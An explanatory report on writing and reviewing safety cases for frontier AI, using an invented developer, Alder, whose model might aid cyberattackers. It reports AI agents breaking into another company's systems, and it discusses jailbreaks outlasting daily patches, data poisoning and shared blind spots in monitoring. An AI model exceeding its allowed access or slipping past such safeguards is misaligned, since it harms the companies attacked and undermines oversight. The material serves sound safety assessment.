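The positive view concerns whether the argument is logically sound. Every branch must end in evidence, a labelled assumption, a reference to a separate case, or a doubt the developer has accepted. At each step, the lower claims and the side-claim must together guarantee the claim above. If they only make it likely, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the reasoning is wrong or a claim is missing, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. Once the argument meets these requirements, the developer can assign probabilities to its claims.

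For the negative view, people try to find flaws in the argument. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of it, and the doubt can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. If the doubt is mistaken, the claim counts as supported again. If it is correct, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system. Either way, the developer can keep a record so that later reviewers with the same worry can see how it was resolved. A colleague raised a defeater when she asked whether Alder's monitoring staff had known about the drill in advance. Under this method, the claim about monitoring would have counted as unsupported until somebody answered her question.

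A developer may accept a doubt that survives investigation as residual only after considering how likely it is to be wrong about the doubt and how bad the consequences could be, and only if the doubt doesn't pose a significant risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to keep count of minor doubts, because ten might be acceptable where 100 would not. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to AI, adds a category for doubts about the outside world that the developer can't control, and suggests monitoring the case while the system is in use. Alder's worry about future jailbreaks belongs in this category. But a doubt isn't small just because the developer can't test the assumption behind it, and this one is probably too large to accept as residual.

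The engineer is finished when no remaining doubt could change the decision. This standard is demanding, but it lets her leave some questions open. If Alder would launch whether novices took nine hours or ten to break into the practice network, she doesn't need to find out which it was.

In eliminative argumentation, the developer starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Alder would start from "low-skilled attackers can get useful help from our model" and list the ways this might be true. Refuting that claim is logically the same as proving its opposite, but the work is different because the developer spends her time looking for ways attackers could get help. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of contrary thinking as a guard against confirmation bias, and cite a report that engineers have used eliminative argumentation successfully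 on real systems.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one way to express progress, which is to report how many defeaters the developer has resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. This can make a thorough search look worse. A team that resolves 9 of 10 defeaters has a higher ratio than one that resolves 24 of 30, although the second team may have found the same ten and 20 more. The ratio also counts all defeaters equally, whether the problem is a typing error or an inbox that nobody reads.

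There is still little evidence of how well this procedure works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people have long challenged safety cases, but that recording the challenges as explicit defeaters is new and needs further evaluation. They also designed the method mainly for systems that their developers understand almost completely, such as aircraft controls, and nobody understands a large language model that well.

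### What people learn by explaining

Psychologists have more direct evidence that explaining something shows people how little they understand it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiment, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as can openers and zips, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

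The overconfidence was greater for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise notes that adults judge their knowledge of the other three much more accurately. This is a problem for safety arguments, which are largely about mechanisms. An engineer can probably judge quite well whether she can recite the release procedure, but she may wrongly believe she can explain how the monitoring software distinguishes an attacker from an honest security tester.

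One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Alder's chief executive knows that the monitoring software catches attackers, and may mistake that for knowing how it catches them.

The illusion of explanatory depth has held up well in later research. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion, so it doesn't seem to be specific to chief executives. Other researchers have found it in children and in experts.

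The experiments establish less than a safety engineer needs. Participants learned that they understood a zip less well than they had thought, but not necessarily which part of their explanation was wrong. An engineer could likewise lower her rating of her own understanding without finding a missing alert. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, also found that explaining one thing exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things, so some of the effect may be general humility. An engineer who has struggled to explain the monitoring software may come away less sure of everything, including the parts she understands well.

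The evidence therefore supports the claim that writing an argument out shows people they know less than they thought. Finding the particular assumption that matters depends on the questions they ask next and on whether they write the explanation themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. If Alder's engineer asked a language model to write the argument for her, she would have a fluent explanation but wouldn't have found out whether she could give one herself.

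### Fallacies in real safety cases

If writing out an argument makes its flaws visible, reviewers should be able to see them. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety cases, two about European air traffic and one about a store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. Two of the researchers independently read each case and marked any reasoning that seemed faulty, then compared notes and agreed on which objections were right.

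| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Fallacies marked by reviewer A | Fallacies marked by reviewer B | Different fallacies after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 9, as a diagram | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Running all European airspace as one system | 2, as a diagram | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in clay | 22, as bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Some of the flaws were serious and easy to explain. In the first case, the writers claimed to have enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, and gave four supporting statements. Only one was relevant, because the others said that aspects of the training had been specified without showing that the specification was good. In the second, the writers argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was. Both reviewers noticed that this argument did not consider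 what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

They agreed on little else. Of the 45 fallacies in the final lists, both reviewers had marked only 8. Part of the disagreement came from one inference that recurred throughout the first case. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times, while B marked it every time. Excluding that type of fallacy, both reviewers had found 4 of the remaining 29. A third reader would probably have found more. As with threat lists, Alder would do better to have two people review the case separately than together.

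As the table shows, the reviewers found 43 fallacies in 11 pages of diagrams and only 2 in 22 pages of prose, but the diagrams may not be the reason. The cases also had different authors and subjects, and the two on air traffic were preliminary. Both reviewers thought the argument about radioactive waste was the most convincing of the three. It may have been a better argument, or its flaws may have been harder to see in prose. Finding out would require giving the same argument to different reviewers in different forms, which Greenwell and colleagues did not do.

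They turned their findings into a checklist of 33 fallacies in eight groups, and planned controlled trials to see whether it would help students and engineers tell good arguments from bad ones. These trials would test the checklist rather than the layout of the argument. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) have since compiled a comparable list of defeaters in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*.

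*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposed automating part of the review of safety arguments, which people do by hand and which requires expensive expertise. Some researchers have suggested writing the arguments in formal logic, so that a computer can check that each step follows. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* examined 20 papers with such proposals. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. Most readers also can't follow formal logic, including managers who need to know why a system is safe before they change how people use it. And although a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from "the testers were as motivated as attackers", it can't check whether that premise is true, which depends on facts such as how Alder paid the testers.

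### Two worked examples for AI

The closest thing to evidence from frontier AI comes from researchers' attempts to write such arguments in full. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024) is the earlier attempt, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. It is a template for inability cases, and sets out how a developer could argue that a model cannot add much to the danger of cyberattacks. Developers were already making this argument implicitly whenever they tested a model, found it weak and released it.

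The argument starts with the danger, then moves to specific ways of causing it, test tasks that stand in for each way, and finally the model's scores. In one branch, the danger is that the model helps someone without technical training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a junior security specialist could, and the tasks are hacking puzzles. A low score supports the safety claim only if the puzzles resemble real attacks, the pass mark separates harmless help from help that is useful to an attacker, and the testers drew out the model's full ability.

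Goemans and colleagues include defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, in their safety case template, and several concern people rather than the model. Evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. A developer may be reluctant to shut down a product that earns money, even if its emergency plan requires this. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know what to test for. An ordinary table of test scores would show hardly any of this. The template offers remedies for some of these problems, such as outside validation of the tasks, and leaves others for a fuller safety case.

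Goemans and colleagues also leave three side-claims as assumptions without evidence, and all three are claims of completeness. The first is that they have considered every relevant aspect of the test tasks, and the second is that they have considered every important reason why testers might underestimate the model. The third is that conventional and novel attacks together make up all attacks. This is true by definition, but the developer still has to show that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk. Because the developer may not be able to foresee these attacks, the template relies mainly on watching for them after release. Goemans and colleagues think uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the main difficulty for frontier AI safety cases.

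The inability argument now belongs mostly to an earlier stage of AI. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on it for current systems. By the following spring, Clymer and colleagues were starting from a model that gives attackers meaningful help when its safeguards are off, so they ruled out an inability case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly moves from inability to safeguards once a model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company's systems by August 2026, so OpenAI could hardly argue that those agents' models were incapable of serious hacking. A developer might still use the argument for a much weaker model, or for a kind of harm that a strong model is bad at causing. The lower half of the template remains more useful, because developers still need to know whether a low score reflects a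 weak model or a weak test.

Clymer and colleagues found a different set of weak points. They use a numerical model to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent, and write out six assumptions behind it, "some of which are false". They believe that a developer can make each assumption conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. But a developer that always overstates the risk may raise false alarms and restrict a model unnecessarily. They also conclude that the approach is hard to use where a few requests can cause serious harm, or where the harm happens quickly.

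Because Clymer and colleagues wrote out their reasoning, a reader can take it further than they did. The developer in their example repairs newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, but during the test it also does so after every three requests that the testers get answered. This would normally make the safeguards look better than they are. Clymer and colleagues justify it with an expert judgement that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. That may be reasonable for someone who needs weeks in a laboratory between questions. But an attacker on Alder's service may use a program that sends the model hundreds of requests an hour, so a jailbreak that works until the next morning could be enough for the entire break-in. If Alder copied the test, it would overestimate its safeguards.

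The claim that the model behaves in tests as it does in use has a similar problem. It could fail because of data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves. Clymer and colleagues dismiss this possibility, arguing that nobody able to do it would want to help novices develop pathogens. They present the safety case as independent of any particular threat, but this argument works only for biology. A criminal group might well want to plant a weakness that helps people break into companies.

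Both papers are limited in the same way as evidence that writing safety cases improves decisions. They describe hypothetical developers, and their writers already specialised in AI safety and may have known about most of these problems before they started. The papers do show that a detailed argument gives a critic something definite to disagree with. A statement that "extensive testing found the safeguards robust" would have hidden the three-answer limit.

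### Dangers outside the argument

Questioning a safety argument step by step reveals what it depends on, but is much less likely to reveal a danger that it doesn't cover. Graydon gives the typical form of a safety argument: the engineers looked for hazards adequately, and every hazard they found is under control, so all hazards are under control. A single accident from a hazard that nobody identified would refute it. The engineers could make the logic valid by changing the first statement to "we have identified all hazards", but then all the uncertainty would be in that statement.

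Bloomfield and Rushby require such a side-claim when an argument goes through hazards one by one. They suggest that a developer might support it with evidence that people diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The students who used STRIDE, a well-accepted method, found about a third of the threats on the answer key. Diligent use of a good method is therefore weak evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

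Near the top of their safety case, Clymer and colleagues claim that the model can push the risk above the limit in only one way, by helping novices along a particular path. They support this with an expert assessment of test results. Most of the case is about that path, and it relies on this one claim to rule out every other way the model could exceed the limit. Greenwell and colleagues use a very similar claim to illustrate arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence for further hazards as proof that there are none. They accept the claim if the developer can point to a sufficiently exhaustive search for hazards, so the developer still has to list threats.

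Alder's top claim covers only low-skilled attackers. Every supporting claim could be true and every defeater resolved even if a skilled gang were using the model to attack 50 companies a week instead of two. Goemans and colleagues noticed the same gap in their template, which covers whether a model makes attackers more skilled but not whether it lets them attack more often. They could see the gap partly because they had written down what they were measuring. Anyone reading Alder's case can question the words "low-skilled" in the top claim, but no step in the argument requires them to.

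## What numerical estimates add to a threat model or safety case

The engineer and the chief executive could both accept Alder's top claim while one takes "significantly more likely" to mean an extra break-in every ten years and the other an extra one every week. They will only discover the difference if somebody puts a number on the claim.

### A risk model for Alder's release

A numerical risk model splits a harm into factors that people can estimate separately, then combines the estimates. Alder's engineer builds one from the threat path she already has. All her figures are invented.

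She starts with 1,000 would-be attackers a year and supposes that 20% of them, or 200, try Alder's model. Ten of those, or 5%, get past the safeguards. The model's help raises each attacker's chance of breaking into a company by 2 percentage points, say from 3% to 5%, so she expects 0.2 additional break-ins a year, or one every five years. Each break-in costs the victim 2 million dollars.

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $2 million = $0.4 million a year

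This is an expected value, an average over many such years. In most years the added harm would be zero, and in a bad year it would be 2 million dollars or more.

The engineer isn't sure of any of these figures, so she does a sensitivity analysis. She varies one factor at a time across the range she finds plausible and holds the others fixed.

| Factor | First estimate | Plausible range | Expected added harm per year |
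|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 1,000 | 700 to 1,500 | $0.28 million to $0.6 million |
| Share who try the model | 20% | 10% to 40% | $0.2 million to $0.8 million |
| Share of those who get past the safeguards | 5% | 1% to 30% | $0.08 million to $2.4 million |
| Added chance of success | 2 points | 1 to 4 points | $0.2 million to $0.8 million |
| Cost of a break-in | $2 million | $1 million to $3 million | $0.2 million to $0.6 million |

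Because the model multiplies its factors, doubling any of them doubles the result. The most important unknown is therefore the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. That ratio is 30 for the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and between two and four for the other factors. If Alder's limit were 1 million dollars a year, only this factor could push the estimate over the limit by itself. The engineer should spend the next month studying the safeguards rather than getting a better count of criminals. A separate value-of-information calculation would show whether the answer would justify a month's delay.

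The exercise also makes her ask what the 5% is a percentage of. She took it from the first outside test, where 2 of 40 requests succeeded, and took the 30% from the harder test, where 11 did. Both are percentages of requests, and the percentage of attackers who succeed could be higher because an attacker can keep trying.

Changing one factor at a time misses cases where several factors change together. If a working jailbreak spreads on a forum, more people will get past the safeguards and more people will try. With 30% getting through and 40% trying, the expected harm is 4.8 million dollars. The analysis also misses any factor that the threat model leaves out. The engineer assumed that each attacker attacks one company a year. But the AI model might do so much of the work that those who get its help attack four companies each, with a 5% chance of success every time. The ten attackers would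 then cause 2 break-ins a year, compared with 0.3 without the AI model, and the added harm would be 3.4 million dollars. That is more than any row of the table shows, and it comes from attack frequency, which the template by Goemans and colleagues also left out.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Alder can measure some of these factors, but nobody keeps a register of would-be attackers. Researchers fill such gaps with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from people who know the field. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, applies this method to one step of an attack. A criminal gang has already tricked its way into a large company's systems and now has to develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters in another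 study had estimated that the gang would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The experts estimated how much a language model would raise that chance.

To tie the answer to something measurable, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve each. They chose five that had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, experts estimated the gang's chance of success if this were the hardest one its language model could solve. They wrote down an estimate and a reason, discussed them in one of two groups, then revised the estimate. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood the task.

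On average, the experts thought the models of the time would raise the gang's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The raw estimates are more informative than these averages. These are the raw estimates for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
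|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of group A closer together but widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A had come to think that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than these tidy, isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Five people can't show much about how discussion affects estimates in general. But a company that had hired only group B would have received an answer of 33% with perfect agreement, and might well have treated that agreement as evidence that the estimate was right.

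Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the matter, because the experts disagreed about what solving a puzzle shows. They recommended studies in which people attempt something close to the real task with and without a model's help, like Alder's trial with novices. Some of the spread in the estimates arose because the experts made different assumptions about how well the target company defended itself, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The experts also had only 15 minutes per puzzle.

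The same organisation later attempted complete models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The models include the frequency that Alder's engineer left out. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided an attack into steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, asked for the chance of each step given success at the one before, and multiplied the answers.

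For each factor, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, combined the values, and repeated the process many times. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses, which shows the experts' uncertainty better than a single figure would.

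Producing these estimates takes a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These specialists worked on only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which could require 50 estimates per person. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

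Both people and simulated experts estimated the factors in the ransomware model. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the factors were multiplied, the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. There is no record of real losses to show which was more accurate. The human estimates also had flaws. One person put a factor at a third of its baseline without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave the same estimate however hard the puzzle was.

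In two of the nine models, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down a capable attacker, which is possible, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to the shape of the ranges. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very large losses that pulled up the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges, so the average fell even where their view of a typical attack had hardly changed, and a reader who saw only the final figure would mistake that drop for a finding about espionage.

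Alder's own average is also sensitive to rare, extreme losses. If one break-in in a hundred hit a hospital group and cost 500 million dollars, the average cost would rise from 2 million to about 7 million dollars, and the expected yearly harm from 0.4 million to 1.4 million. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such losses separately. They also note that a decision-maker may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

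Using the nine models would not have answered Alder's main question, because they were built on the assumption that attackers have full use of the AI. The researchers left out safeguards because they judged that people could still get past them on even the best AI models, though they say a factor for safeguards would be easy to add and will become more important. In Alder's model, this factor has the widest range. No single factor stood out in the SaferAI models as the main source of uncertainty, so a sensitivity analysis will not always identify one factor to investigate first.

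The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as judging which risks deserve attention first. Relying on comparisons is sensible if the errors are about the same size in every model, because they then largely cancel out. But the problem with the narrow ranges affected some models much more than others, so the comparisons need checking too.

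### Confidence in a whole argument

A risk estimate is different from the level of confidence in the argument for it. Suppose Alder rewrites its top claim as "the expected added harm is below 1 million dollars a year". The chief executive still needs to know how likely that claim is to be true. Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is 95% confident in the forecast. A developer can often gain confidence by making a weaker claim. If the chief executive would accept a limit of 5 million dollars a year, Alder could claim that instead and be more confident in it.

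Suppose the top claim depends on five others, all of which have to be true, and the engineer is 95% confident in each. If the five are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails, she can multiply their probabilities to get 77% confidence in the top claim (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77).

If she doesn't know how the claims depend on each other, she can only give a range. At worst, no two claims ever fail together, so the five doubts of 5% add up to 25% and leave 75%. At best, they all fail in the same circumstances, for example if they all rely on test results that the testers invented. The doubts then overlap completely and leave 95%. With 20 claims instead of five, assuming independence gives 36%, and the range runs from 0% to 95%, so the chief executive learns almost nothing from it.

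A shared cause of failure is better than separate ones when every claim has to hold, but worse when either of two defences would be enough. Suppose Alder's filters miss 10% of attacks and its account monitoring also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, as may happen when an attacker splits up the job, 10% get past, ten times the estimate that assumes independence.

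Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to a small part of the inability template by Goemans and colleagues. They assessed the claim that a developer would notice a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three others, which are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff update the safety case within five, and that the model is offline a day later. These three claims and the side-claims make seven components. When Barrett and colleagues multiplied illustrative probabilities for the components, such as 60% for the monitoring, they got about 20% confidence in the main claim. The more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding up the doubts gives a valid minimum whether or not the claims are independent.

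The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to reach 95% confidence in this one claim. One component is that executives will shut down a product within a day, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone 99.3% sure of that. A full safety case also has many more components, and 95% may be too low for the most dangerous systems.

Some of this pessimism comes from the method itself, because every additional uncertain claim lowers the score. A developer who breaks a vague step into four precise ones may therefore get a lower score for a better argument. Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to correct for this by hand, but then the result depends on another judgement. A score of 77% means there is a 23% chance that at least one of Alder's five claims is false. The chance of disaster may be lower, since the model might still do little harm if a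 claim is false.

To estimate the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, and judged it better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. They then used it to estimate how likely eight defeaters in the template were to be justified. The estimate for the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down was 67%. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, a range too narrow to be much help in deciding which doubt to tackle first. When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates typically moved by only a few percentage points. They count this reproducibility as an advantage over human judgement, but it doesn't show that the estimates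 are accurate.

Confidence in the argument matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. In the invented safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly probability of catastrophe had to be below one in ten million. Suppose a developer calculates a risk below that limit, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the real probability is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a risk of one in 20,000, or 500 times the limit. Refining the original calculation would make almost no difference to the total risk.

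### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Researchers have proposed many other, more complex ways to calculate confidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them for NASA. Five use Bayesian belief networks, in which the analyst specifies how the probability of each claim depends on others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence about it. The last takes a weighted average.

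Graydon and Holloway first looked for evidence that the twelve techniques work. Only two had undergone any empirical assessment. Proponents usually offered a single worked example with a plausible result, which can't show that a technique is reliable in other cases. Graydon and Holloway then tried to reproduce each example and, where possible, changed it slightly to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer. They kept the original structure and rules as far as they could, to rule out misuse of the technique as the explanation. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. The lack of counterexamples for the other three is weak evidence that those techniques work, because Graydon and Holloway could not reproduce the examples for two of them.

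A plausible formula could give a misleading result. Suppose Alder averages its confidence in five claims, all of which have to be true. The engineer is 99% sure of each of four claims but only 10% sure that anyone reads the alerts at night. The average is 81%, which seems fairly strong. But confidence that all five are true can't exceed 10%, because the argument fails if nobody reads the alerts.

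A counterexample shows that a technique sometimes fails, but it doesn't show that the technique does worse than an experienced engineer's unaided judgement, which also sometimes fails. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might still do better on average than the alternatives, but say its proponents would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this. They conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. Adding up the doubts avoids the averaging mistake but doesn't correct bad estimates.

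### Disagreement and false precision

SaferAI argues that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Its pilot study partly supports this, since two groups with the same information gave estimates 25 points apart. But the written reasons did much to show what the disagreement was about. A reviewer could have asked whether hacking puzzles resemble real malware development without requesting any percentages, and Goemans and colleagues had already included that question in their template. The numbers showed how large the disagreement was, which the two groups might otherwise have kept thinking was over a detail.

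The objection to numerical estimates is that they make guesses look like measurements. Graydon and Holloway worry that apparent rigour may lead decision-makers to trust what an earlier critic called "superficially plausible nonsense". The pilot study also supports this objection. The five experts' final estimates for the fourth puzzle average 48%, a figure none of them gave. If only that average went into a risk model, the chief executive would see a moderate estimate and not the two incompatible views that the exercise had found.

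The two positions are mostly about different uses of the same numbers. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield writes that the purpose of probabilities in a safety case is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". Barrett and colleagues similarly found it hard to produce credible figures but thought that trying could improve the case. None of these studies compared decisions made with and without numbers, so the claim that numbers improve decisions rests on reasoning and a few examples. The claim is most convincing for choosing what to investigate next, because a rough range can be enough. Alder's engineer can be wrong about the number of attackers by half and still be right to test the safeguards first. To certify with the same model that the harm is below 1 million dollars a year, she would need to know the share of attackers who get past those safeguards, and her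 two tests gave very different estimates of it.

If she reports only "0.4 million dollars a year", the chief executive won't see the result of the second test. She could instead provide the table of ranges and note that nobody has yet estimated how many companies each attacker could target. This is less tidy, but it gives the chief executive something to ask about.

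## How a safety case can mislead, and what outside review corrects

Alder's engineer chooses which of her test results the chief executive sees first, and she knows the company wants to launch. This can distort the case even if she is honest. She had no particular reason to check the outside testers' work when they got help with only 2 of 40 requests, but she might spend a day looking for mistakes in the harder test, where they got help with 11. If she looks this hard only at unwelcome results, she may find reasons to discard some of them, while all the welcome ones stay in the case.

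### Leveson's objection

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) made it the best-known objection to safety cases. A team assigned to argue that a system is safe will collect support for that conclusion and neglect evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

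She has also suggested that the bias can spread to the regulator, who starts to think like the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversary. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the same thing doesn't happen in civil aviation. The US aviation authority lets certain engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturer, approve parts of a design on its behalf. If confirmation bias were such a big problem, those engineers should suffer from it badly. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the list, says that assessors who work with safety cases seem to work the same way as assessors in civil aviation. Some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems.

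These are impressions, and people are bad at noticing a bias they share. The impressions are also about assessors, whereas Leveson worries mainly about the people who write safety cases. But as Ladkin's question shows, the objection may apply to self-assessment in general. A company that submits test reports also wants approval, and its engineers can check bad results more carefully than good ones. A safety case adds a further danger because its writer is told to argue for a particular answer.

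Researchers who favour safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk credible, though they reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs goes further and says that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

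### Experiments with intelligence analysts

There is so little research on safety cases that the most relevant experiments come from intelligence analysis. Intelligence analysts also have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and government handbooks in the US and Britain recommend analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to protect them from confirmation bias. The analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Having to fill in every box is meant to stop her from skipping evidence that conflicts with the explanation she prefers.

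Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on a problem with a known correct probability. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and analysts who used it were less likely to take account of base rates (how common each explanation is to begin with). Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, had reported that the ACH group's probabilities in the same experiment were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate.

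An example from Alder shows how a grid can lead someone to neglect base rates. Suppose an analyst has to decide whether an account belongs to an attacker or an honest customer. The account shows a pattern of requests found in 90% of attackers' accounts and 10% of honest customers' accounts. In the grid, this counts as evidence against an honest customer, so the analyst concludes that the account belongs to an attacker. But if 10 of every 1,000 accounts belong to attackers, then 9 attackers and 99 honest customers show the pattern. The chance that this account belongs to an attacker is 9 in 108, or about 8%.

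In another experiment, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario. Karvetski and Mandel, in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), used evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found that the judgments of people who used ACH were no more coherent than those of people who didn't.

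These experiments don't directly test Leveson's claim. The analysts had no product to sell, so the results can't show how much bias comes from being told to argue for safety. But they do count against a common reply to her, that requiring a place for contrary evidence will solve the problem. Alder's engineer can fill a column headed "defeaters" with ten doubts she already knows how to answer. A safety argument has the advantage of showing how claims depend on each other, while the ACH grid encourages analysts to treat each piece of evidence separately. But nobody has shown that this advantage overcomes the bias of a writer with an interest in the answer.

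### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod MR2, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, had flown for about 30 years before anyone wrote a full safety case for it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work from 2001, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the case in 2005. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems handed over its part of the safety case with about 40% of the hazards still "open", meaning not yet fully assessed and controlled, and 30% "unclassified". One open hazard was the risk of fire from a duct that carried very hot air close to a fuel tank. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably touched the hot duct.

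Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, published his findings in 2009. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the Nimrod's safety case was "riddled with errors", "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, so writing the case became a matter of completing the paperwork. He also found that QinetiQ had supported BAE Systems' work without properly checking it.

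This fits Leveson's objection well. If everyone already believes that an aircraft is safe, an unfinished entry about a hot duct looks like a gap in the records, and people naturally respond by completing the records. The duct was on the list, so the failure wasn't in listing it. Alder would also learn little from an independent adviser's approval of its case unless it knew what the adviser had read.

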